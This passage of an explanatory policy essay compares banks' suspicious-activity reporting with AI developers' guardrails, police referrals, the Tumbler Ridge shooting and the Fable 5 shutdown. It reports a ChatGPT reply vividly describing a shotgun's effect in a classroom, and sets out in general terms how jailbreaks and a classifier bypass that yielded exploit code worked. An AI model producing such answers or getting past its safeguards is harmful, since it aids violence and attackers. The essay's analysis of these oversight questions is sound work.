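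Other users don't know that a guardrail has been triggered. Anthropic tells people when a less capable model has answered in place of Fable, but if a developer made the switch silently, users would think the main model was bad at biology. They might still cancel, but the developer wouldn't learn that its threshold was the reason. Logging a request or marking an account for later review is normally invisible too, so users don't press developers to change the thresholds for those actions.

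Takáts's model most closely matches flags that a developer sends to someone else to review, such as those Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards send to a customer's security team. If Anthropic expects blame for threats it fails to flag but none for wasting the team's time, it has the same reason to send too many cases as a bank has to file too many SARs. But the customer can complain or cancel, which the police can't do when an AI company reports a user to them.

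## When should an AI company report a user to the authorities?

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI referred fewer than one user in a million. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

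A referral resembles a SAR, but it can have much more serious consequences for the user. Marta's SAR stays in a database until an investigator searches for her name, whereas a referral about a threat to kill someone is meant to send police to the user's door. OpenAI therefore sets its threshold well above the "reason to suspect" that requires a bank to report.

### The rules developers have written for themselves

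AI developers largely decide for themselves when to report threats of violence to the police. In 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described a small team that reviewed conversations when the company's systems detected a user planning to harm others. The team could ban accounts, and if it found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company might refer the case to police. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI did not automatically refer users who talked about harming themselves, because it wanted to protect their privacy.

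OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's current process. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They send the most serious cases for deeper investigation, in which the risk is rated against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on the hard cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This closely resembles a bank's sequence of alert, case and report, except that a bank is legally required to file a report once its suspicion is strong enough.

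Anthropic has published less about when it contacts the police without being asked. When a government requests data, Anthropic requires a subpoena, a warrant or other valid legal process, unless it believes an emergency may result in imminent physical harm or death. But according to Tech Jack Solutions, a privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 lets the company volunteer conversations to police on a "good faith belief" that it should. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that Anthropic reported two conversations within six weeks and has published no threshold for either.

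In a case that made the news in October, a Florida woman allegedly threatened in a chat with Claude to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and later mentioned getting a new gun. Anthropic's human reviewers reported her, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home.

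Anthropic may have a lower threshold for reporting users who threaten its own people. *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), an article in the San Francisco Focal, a small local news site, says the company filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices. Five of the threats were made in Claude conversations, and Anthropic gave police the users' identities even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. Anyone may report a threat against themselves, but if the account is right, a user who rants to Claude about Anthropic may be more likely to be visited by police than one who rants about a neighbour.

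### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before killing herself, DW reports.

OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting, after an automated system flagged it in June 2025 and staff reviewed it. According to The Decoder, the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Some wanted to, but management decided against it. The Republic reports that the company's stated threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and OpenAI said it had seen no credible or imminent planning. It contacted the police only after the shooting.

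Sixteen days after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would refer the same account to the authorities under its current protocol (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, the means or the timing.

The rule kept the words "imminent" and "credible", but the amount of evidence staff needed before applying them changed. An outsider comparing the published thresholds from before and after would hardly notice the difference, although it was large enough to reverse the decision in this case.

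O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the shooting. She didn't say whether anyone had rechecked accounts that were already banned. Banks review past activity after they fix a faulty threshold, as U.S. Bank did with its old transactions. A developer that loosens its referral rule could likewise recheck its most worrying bans of the past year, which would take little work compared with reading new traffic.

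The ban achieved little. After police released the shooter's name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed. O'Leary promised to strengthen that system, periodically review the thresholds at which software flags possible violence and, as Canadian ministers had asked, set up direct contacts with the country's police.

It is harder to say whether a referral would have saved anyone. Israel National News reports that local police already knew the shooter, had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, so one more report might have changed nothing. But the strongest argument for telling the police is that they could have combined what OpenAI read about gun violence in a chat with something the company didn't know, that there had been guns in the house. Marta's bank caught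 her in the same way, by combining a software alert with a teller's note.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW's report. In September the province sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon (2026), *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province filed the suit in California, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

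Days later, a news article reported what the chats allegedly contained, including a vivid description by ChatGPT of how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. Sharma said she was shocked (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). She asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and by late October the company was challenging that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

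If the account of the chats is accurate, the first failure was that no guardrail blocked the shotgun answer, and the failure of a referral rule came second. Blocking the answer would not have required judging whether the user was serious.

### Where reporting is compulsory

US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs it, reviews the reports and passes them to the right police force.

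According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. That is some 300 times the rate at which it refers users to police. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* states that the company reports and bans any user who tries to generate or upload child sexual abuse material, which leaves reviewers little to weigh up. The image is usually the offence, so they don't have to predict what somebody will do next.

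These totals are a poor guide to the number of offenders. OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user or one image, and its count includes follow-ups to earlier reports. Totals can also rise because a company changes how it searches for abuse. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, an eightfold increase. For the first period, it described matching uploads against fingerprints of known images, and by the second it had added classifiers, which can find new ones. Quite possibly, the amount of abuse barely changed. *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives the same warning about such statistics.

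A report's usefulness depends on what the company includes in it. OpenAI's reports "may contain" details of the user and the victim as well as the content. A report with an image but no clue to who uploaded it gives police little to investigate, yet it counts toward the total the same as a full report.

The legal duty also seems to have shaped what OpenAI looked for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because of the law, child exploitation material, but not for users in psychological distress.

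In November 2026 OpenAI added a milder step, a warning for ChatGPT users who try to find abusive material, Newsroom America reports. The company deletes the conversation, pauses the account for 24 hours and points the user towards help. Repeated attempts can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. Users whose searches find nothing therefore get a warning first, which makes sense if some of them can still be deterred.

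### Is there pressure to report too much?

Banks over-report when regulators punish them only for failing to report, when reports carry little information, when an extra report costs almost nothing, and when nobody tells them which reports were useful. Some of these conditions also apply to AI companies.

An AI company risks a much larger penalty for failing to report a dangerous user than for reporting a harmless one. *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a LessWrong essay, counts more than twenty cases that accuse OpenAI of failing to act on users who were moving towards violence or suicide. The essay argues that Anthropic wrote its "good faith" clause in response, since a company can defend disclosing a user's information much more easily than failing to prevent a death. That motive is a guess, but the incentive is real. A developer that sends police to a harmless user risks bad publicity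 and some cancelled subscriptions. This is more than a bank risks by filing a needless SAR, but far less than British Columbia's lawsuit could cost.

Punishing AI companies only for the threats they notice could lead some of them to look less, as U.S. Bank did when it stopped its below-the-line tests. OpenAI faces hard questions about Tumbler Ridge because its software caught the account and its employees argued about it. A developer that had never scanned for violence would have no flag to explain. Banks can't easily use the excuse that they weren't looking, because the law requires them to monitor.

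A referral gives police more than the yes or no they would get in Takáts's model, but it can leave out half the conversation. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a USA Today story, reports that the sheriff's office received two months of his messages without ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read them thought he was rehearsing and planning rather than venting vaguely. The woman had also kept screenshots of his threats and harassment. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation.

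A Brazilian case is more troubling. OpenAI passed the FBI information about a 36-year-old farmer, and the FBI sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. Police accused him of discussing plans over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the chat, Rijo reports. The chatbot's replies matter because they can show whether "I'll do it tonight" was a confession or part of a story the chatbot was helping to write. Replies can also embarrass the developer, as the British Columbia case shows, so the developer alone shouldn't choose what to send.

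People have to read a conversation before OpenAI refers it, which takes staff time and so partly limits the number of reports. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. Once someone has read a case, though, sending it to the police takes little more work than closing it. Delay is also a problem when the test is whether a threat is imminent, because by the time a reviewer opens a two-week-old flag, the attack may have happened or the user may have calmed down.

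Little is public about police feedback on referrals. OpenAI linked to two news stories, one of them about the farmer, to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plans, but it did not give the share of referrals that police found useful. Without that figure, OpenAI can't show whether its reviewers have become too reluctant or too quick to report.

Referrals have probably risen since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because OpenAI now refers cases that it would have closed in 2025, but we can't confirm this from the published numbers. The first of OpenAI's planned six-monthly safety reports is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, so it will have no baseline from before the shooting unless it adds older figures.

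Governments are asking OpenAI for more user data. According to OpenAI, requests for account data without message content rose from 224 in the second half of 2025 to 620 in the first half of 2026. Requests for the content of conversations rose from 75 to 146 over the same period, and emergency requests from 10 to 28. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the 10 emergency requests from the second half of 2025. These figures show that police have become more interested in chat records, but they don't measure how often OpenAI contacts police first.

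### What would a lower bar cost?

British Columbia's government and the law firm Edelson are among those who think OpenAI should have called the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* stresses that people inside the company saw the danger and leaders overruled them. On this view, a debate among a dozen employees about whether to call the police is itself a good reason to call them.

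OpenAI defended itself in February by saying that it has to balance safety against privacy and avoid the harm that overly broad referrals could do, The Verge reported. Critics of its referral rule had feared that harm in 2025. They pointed out that a malicious user could pose as someone else and type threats into ChatGPT to get that person raided, according to Briefly's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. They also warned that armed officers often make a mental health crisis worse, and cited a man whom police killed earlier that year after he lost touch with reality while using a chatbot.

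An invented example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a developer bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of those users will later attack someone. Reviewers pick out the 500 accounts that worry them most, which include three of the five future attackers. Suppose also that a police visit prevents an attack 20% of the time, because officers may find nothing they can act on.

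| | Future attackers | Harmless users | Attacks prevented | Harmless users visited per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **500 most worrying accounts** | 3 | 497 | 0.6 | about 830 |
| **Other 9,500 accounts** | 2 | 9,498 | 0.4 | about 24,000 |

Many people would accept 830 unnecessary police visits to stop one school shooting, but far fewer would accept 24,000, especially if some of those visits ended in an arrest or a death. So someone can believe that OpenAI should have reported the Tumbler Ridge account, which a dozen employees had singled out for discussion, without believing that it should report every user it bans for violence. The answer also depends heavily on how often a visit prevents an attack. If police prevented half of the attacks they heard about, the 830 visits would fall to about 330.

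The calculation leaves out people who stop confiding in chatbots. Slashdot's headline calls the Florida woman's chat with Claude a "diary", and plenty of people use chatbots that way. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a police visit may say nothing, and then the developer loses the warning and the chance to talk them down. A more determined attacker would leave out the incriminating details. This effect is hard to measure because a developer can't count conversations that never took place.

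Some newer measures don't involve the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on seriously hurting someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent knows the child and can look in the bedroom, so the threshold for alerting a parent can reasonably be lower than the one for alerting the police, though an alert could endanger a teenager whose parent is violent.

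A clearing house could also make a lower reporting threshold safer. NCMEC reviews reports of child abuse before any local officer acts on them. A similar body for threats could compare a developer's report with police records, such as earlier visits or a gun licence, and send officers only when the combined evidence looked serious. In Tumbler Ridge, it might have connected the chats with the firearms. But it would also keep a growing file on people who had said something frightening to a chatbot and done nothing. Fox raised the same objection to needless SARs, though those record bank transactions rather than private thoughts.

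## How does outside scrutiny move a threshold?

Outside scrutiny usually leads banks to lower their alert thresholds, because regulators, police and journalists can find a missed crime far more easily than a needless alert. After a court convicts a launderer, an examiner can open the bank's records, find the payments, which by then look obviously suspicious, and ask why nobody checked them. A thousand alerts about honest customers attract no such attention, because analysts closed each one in a few minutes, the customers never knew, and the files show that staff followed the procedures.

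### HSBC's untested thresholds

In December 2021 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined HSBC Bank £63.9 million for weaknesses in its transaction monitoring between March 2010 and March 2018. HSBC's automated systems checked hundreds of millions of transactions a month. The FCA found three main failures. Until 2014 the bank did not consider whether its scenarios covered the relevant risks. It did not properly test and update the settings that determined whether a transaction looked suspicious, and it failed to check that the data in its systems was accurate and complete.

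Some of HSBC's thresholds made it almost impossible for a scenario to find anything, according to Vixio's *Weak Automated AML Procedures Cost HSBC £64m*, much like TD Bank's Zelle scenario. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes two customers HSBC missed. One, a construction company director who took part in a tax fraud using fake companies, received 16 suspicious deposits in one day. The other had gone to prison for smuggling cigarettes and owed the tax authority £1.2 million.

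A bank should clearly catch customers like these, and the FCA's announcement does not mention false alerts. The only way to fix a threshold that almost never produces an alert is to lower it. But the FCA's complaint was about testing, and careful testing can also justify a higher threshold. Managers still have more reason to lower a threshold than to raise it, because lowering it only means paying for more analysts, while raising it may mean having to defend the choice years later to an examiner who knows the name of a criminal it let through.

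Needless alerts attract a regulator's attention when they pile up. Vixio reports that after 2016, design problems in two of HSBC's scenarios left many alerts overdue, which delayed the discovery of suspicious activity. The regulator was concerned about the delay, and probably would not have noticed the waste if HSBC had hired enough analysts to close every needless alert on time.

A regulator can also order a bank to check old payments again under lower thresholds, which is known as a look-back. The cost can wipe out whatever the bank saved by setting its threshold too high. For example, the invented bank could save $15 million a year by raising its monthly cash threshold from $48,000 to $60,000. If a regulator objects five years later, the bank may have to review the 500,000 alerts it avoided. At $150 each, that costs $75 million, which is everything it saved. If the regulator also fines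 it $675 million, raising the threshold loses money on average unless the chance of getting caught is below 10%. A bank that sets its threshold too low faces no similar cost, because regulators don't order banks to count needless alerts or apologise to the customers affected.

Scrutiny of one part of a bank can spread to others. According to The National (2021), the FCA ordered a wider review of HSBC's policies after the US Department of Justice warned the bank that its American subsidiary was failing to monitor wire transfers from Mexico. A British court fined NatWest £265 million the same week HSBC was fined. A compliance officer at a third bank would have noticed both fines.

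Banks don't always respond to the threat of a penalty, however. The FCA said people had repeatedly pointed out HSBC's problems, yet the failings lasted eight years. TD Bank's executives studied U.S. Bank's punishment and still let their own testing lapse. Banks keep their thresholds secret, so outsiders can't measure how much a fine changes them. The case that scrutiny lowers thresholds rests mostly on the incentives and on accounts such as Fox's, in which examiners judged banks by how many reports they filed.

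### Fable 5's launch and its safety margin

Outsiders can sometimes see an AI guardrail's threshold move. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards cautiously. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and for the time being they sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

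Comparing that 5% of sessions with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's earlier weapons classifiers flagged overstates the difference, because a session can contain many queries. If every session had 20 queries and the flags fell at random, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of queries. That would still be about five times the earlier rate, partly because the new classifiers cover more subjects.

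At launch, Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research and labs work, called the settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic planned to loosen them and expected harmless requests to trigger fewer fallbacks as testing continued. Three weeks later, it had made the cybersecurity safeguards stricter instead.

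In July Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The list helps explain what the safety margin contains, and therefore what was tightened.

| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| **High-risk dual use** | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
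| **Low-risk dual use** | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| **Benign** | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

The safety margin is mostly the low-risk requests that Anthropic blocks, plus some benign ones. Tom's request for a working exploit is high-risk, so Anthropic intends to block it even though he works for the hospital. If he had asked Fable only to check whether the old server had the known flaw, his request would have been low-risk, and the classifier might have let it through.

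The margin also protects against *jailbreaks*, which are requests worded to get past the safeguards. Suppose dangerous requests normally score at least 0.60 and the threshold is 0.30. A jailbreak that lowers any score by 0.20 gets a fairly harmless request past the classifier by cutting its score from 0.45 to 0.25. A dangerous request that would have scored 0.65 now scores 0.45, so the classifier still blocks it. If the threshold were 0.55, the same jailbreak would get the dangerous request through. A stronger jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.40 would get it through at either threshold.

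But a wide margin gives outsiders more failures to find. When a model answers a request that its classifier usually blocks, the answer looks like a breach, even if the request was harmless and the developer blocks such requests only as a precaution. A developer with a narrow margin would have allowed the same request, and nobody would have reported it.

### Nineteen days offline

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. But Xander Davies, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, said on June 9 that his team had developed a jailbreak for single questions in only a few hours. With two more days' work, it sometimes succeeded on tasks with several steps, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

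Another finding had more serious consequences. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The finding reached US officials. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senior officials in several calls that the method was a narrow bypass, not a full jailbreak.

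On June 12, three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. IBTimes UK reports that a source told *Fortune* the company had 90 minutes to do it.

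On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says this classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Was the bypass dangerous?

Anthropic argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. The company therefore considers the behaviour low-risk and places it within the safety margin.

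This is a strong argument, and it weakens the case for the new classifier as well as the ban. When the classifier catches the technique, it sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. Opus might refuse, but if it doesn't, the user gets much the same answer as before.

The demonstration code fits the argument less well, because Fable 5 had produced something close to what its classifiers were supposed to stop. Anthropic's July list puts exploit development in the high-risk category, which the company means to block. However, a short demonstration of a known type of flaw is much less dangerous than a finished attack tool, and other models could write this code too.

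The government saw the episode differently. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, officials said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and they acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and take the model offline. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence".

Officials had some reason to worry even if the vulnerabilities in the report were minor. On June 12, nobody could rule out that the same technique would uncover flaws that only Fable 5 could find, and the British researchers' progress made a broader jailbreak look plausible. Shutting the model down while experts checked followed the same logic as Anthropic's safety margin.

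The shutdown itself harmed security, because people who defend computer systems also lost access to the models. Cybersecurity researchers signed an open letter calling the ban dangerous, according to SentiSense's *US Bans Fable 5 Release Due to Alleged National Security Concerns*. CNAS mainly criticises the lack of a process. It wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them against other companies' models before anyone decides how to respond. This process would have answered the question Anthropic and the government disagreed on. Anthropic says researchers at the Center have since tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong, which makes the original shutdown harder to justify.

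### Who pays for a stricter guardrail?

Much as in banking, outsiders found one visible miss, Anthropic tightened its controls, and a large number of harmless users now have requests flagged. Anthropic gave a figure for how well the new classifier blocks the reported technique, but none for how many more harmless requests it flags.

A rough calculation shows what the missing figure could mean. Suppose programmers send Fable 10 million harmless requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flags an extra 1 in 1,000. If each of those 10,000 interruptions wastes two minutes, programmers lose about 330 hours a day, or some 120,000 hours a year. At $50 an hour, that costs about $6 million a year. The classifier would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by 0.6 percentage points, but it would barely reduce that chance if attackers can get the same help from Opus 4.8.

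The officials who approved Fable's return did not have to make this calculation, and Anthropic had a strong reason to skip it. The company lost sales every day Fable was offline, while a programmer who hits a false alarm during debugging will usually grumble and keep working. A developer in that position would accept almost any classifier that got its model back online.

The comparison with banks is limited because the government used an export control, not an examination. An examiner checks whether a bank's procedures are sound and allows for some misses. HSBC could study the findings against it, settle early for a 30% discount and stay open throughout. Anthropic had to act at once because of one reported bypass. The directive specified who could not use the models but set no standard for how well the safeguards had to work. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude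 Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the measure an escalation in the use of export controls.

The misses were different too, because HSBC had failed to spot real criminals, whereas researchers found the Fable bypass by testing the model, and Anthropic's account mentions no attack that used it. Anthropic then trained a classifier to block one kind of behaviour, which was a narrower fix than lowering the threshold would have been. The extra false alarms therefore fell mainly on people writing and debugging code, not on biologists.

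A regulator would also struggle to order a look-back at an AI company. At launch, Anthropic said it would keep business customers' conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days and then delete nearly all of them. An examiner who arrived two months after an attack might find the conversations deleted, whereas British investigators were able to study eight years of HSBC's monitoring.

### Scoring how serious a bypass is

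Anthropic's July document also proposed a way to avoid another fight of this kind. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rates a jailbreak on four measures:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- *Breadth* is how many different kinds of attack the same technique works for.
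- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that took specialists months to find can score zero.

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. For a jailbreak at the top of the scale, such as one that criminals are using to attack power grids, Anthropic says it would start deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

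On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would be CJS-0, because other models could do the same things. CNAS had published its own four measures before Fable returned, and one of them is also whether a jailbreak unlocks anything that people can't already get elsewhere. That overlap is some reason to trust Anthropic's scale, though it is fair to be suspicious because the company drafted it just after a dispute and it supports the company's side. CNAS also measures whether a jailbreak works only for a single question or also for long tasks that the model carries out by itself, which Anthropic's scale leaves out. By that measure, the British team's jailbreak became more serious when it began to work on multi-step tasks.

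The capability measure depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. This makes sense for old flaws that most people have fixed, but less sense for general abilities, because each new model adds to what counts as already available. If several developers release models that can plan an attack, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in the next model scores zero, even though the ability is just as dangerous.

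The scale also errs on the side of caution, because an assessor can raise a jailbreak's final level above the calculated one, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but can never lower it. This protects against a developer who wants to play down a problem, but an assessor who thinks the calculated level is too high cannot correct it.

Some outside researchers worry more that developers will ignore them. Adam Gleave and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own deadlines for fixing them and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers, so people with fewer contacts probably fare worse. By contrast, Anthropic had a new classifier ready less than three weeks after Amazon's report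 reached Washington. A shared severity scale could give researchers grounds to demand a fix and developers grounds to resist a shutdown.

Software companies already use a similar system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to rate how severe a software flaw is. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from two decades of experience with CVSS and related systems. One lesson is that attackers may rarely use a severe flaw, so security teams also consult a separate score for how likely attackers are to exploit it. The CJS scale combines severity and likelihood into one total, so a modest but widely known jailbreak could get the same level as a severe one that only a few experts could find.

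The idea has now spread beyond Anthropic. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks on what they let attackers do, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The proposed system would make the next response more proportionate only if officials agreed to use it and someone could score a new jailbreak within hours, whereas Anthropic and the government took about two weeks to review Amazon's.

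### Would AI examiners count both kinds of mistake?

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November, would place teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, an idea taken partly from the oversight of large banks. The examiners would have full access to the models and would test whether each model's safeguards match its risk, measured on a common hazard scale that government agencies would publish within six months.

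Permanent examiners could have handled Amazon's report better than a sudden export control did. They would already have known how the classifiers worked, and could have run the same prompts on other models that afternoon. But the proposal limits them to national security and keeps them out of business decisions. An examiner with that job would look for dangerous requests that got through, and would have little reason to ask how many programmers the classifier had interrupted. The banks' experience suggests that developers would respond by blocking more.

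A simple remedy would be to require examiners to report both numbers, and the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis already does something like this. On December 1 it launched an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaking methods (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). A developer that blocks too much should therefore lose points where customers can see it. But the index will discourage only refusals of the kinds of harmless request that its tests include, so a model could score well and still turn away hospital technicians like Tom.

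## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged, and should they be told?

A suspicious activity report harms an innocent customer only through what the bank may do next, such as holding a payment, rejecting a deposit, or restricting or closing the account. The report itself doesn't affect the customer's money or account. Rosa, an invented customer, owns a salon near Marta's and deposits about $9,400 in cash twice a week because that is what the salon earns. If her bank freezes the account for ten days while it investigates, she can't pay her staff or her landlord, even if the analyst later clears her.

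A bank may want to drop a customer like Rosa even when it believes her. Suppose her account earns the bank $1,200 a year and her deposits trigger ten alerts. At $150 an alert, the rather high figure from the Bank Policy Institute's survey, clearing her costs $1,500, so the bank loses $300 a year. At $75 an alert, it would keep her. It would also keep a restaurant chain that triggers ten alerts but earns it $20,000, even at the higher figure. Such closures therefore probably fall most heavily on small customers in cash-heavy trades, and a bank that makes this calculation for a whole trade may refuse everyone in it.

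A report can also count against a customer later. The American Banker opinion article *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* argues that banks used to be able to file a SAR, consider the matter closed and keep the customer, but that recent FinCEN guidance pushes them to reconsider the relationship. If that is right, a defensive report could lead a bank to close the account of someone it doesn't really suspect. Outsiders can't easily measure this harm. Researchers can survey people who have lost accounts, but neither group can find out which closures followed a SAR.

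### Why banks keep quiet

If Rosa asks whether her bank has reported her, the bank can't tell her. The Bank Secrecy Act forbids it to disclose a SAR, or anything that would reveal that one exists, to the person concerned. The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which FinCEN and four banking regulators issued on September 2, gives three reasons for this rule. Disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who file reports. The last reason matters less for AI guardrails, because no one can threaten a classifier, but it matters again once a developer's employees review conversations or call the police.

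Secrecy about the rules also makes evasion harder. Launderers split deposits to stay under the published $10,000 limit, so the government sometimes lowers it in particular areas. Under an order that FinCEN reissued in September, money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). To move $50,000 there without a cash report, a launderer needs at least 51 transactions instead of five. But the order is public and lists the zip codes it covers, so the launderer can drive to one that isn't listed. A family sending $1,200 in cash to relatives probably won't make that drive, and will be recorded in the government's database.

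When people know about a limit, their attempts to avoid it can also expose them. Marta's bank caught her partly because she immediately took back $2,500 when a teller mentioned the form. Rosa would probably have let the teller fill it in. Telling Marta about the rule gave the bank better evidence of her intentions than her deposits had.

### What a bank may tell its customer

According to the September statement, a bank must keep a SAR secret, but it may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the transactions that led to it. The bank may ask Rosa where her cash comes from, tell her that it has restricted her account because of suspected fraud, or explain that it is closing the account over suspicious activity. This is legal even if Rosa knows enough about banking to guess that a SAR exists.

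None of the examples describes the scenario or threshold that raised the alert. Rosa could learn that her cash deposits looked suspicious to the bank without learning that three in 15 days was enough to raise an alert.

The statement changes no law. It grew out of a 2025 request for ideas on reducing payment fraud. Commenters responding to that request asked how openly banks could talk to customers during an investigation. Openness can protect customers, because someone who receives stolen money for a stranger may not realise that this is laundering. A warning from the bank might stop them that day, while a secret report wouldn't.

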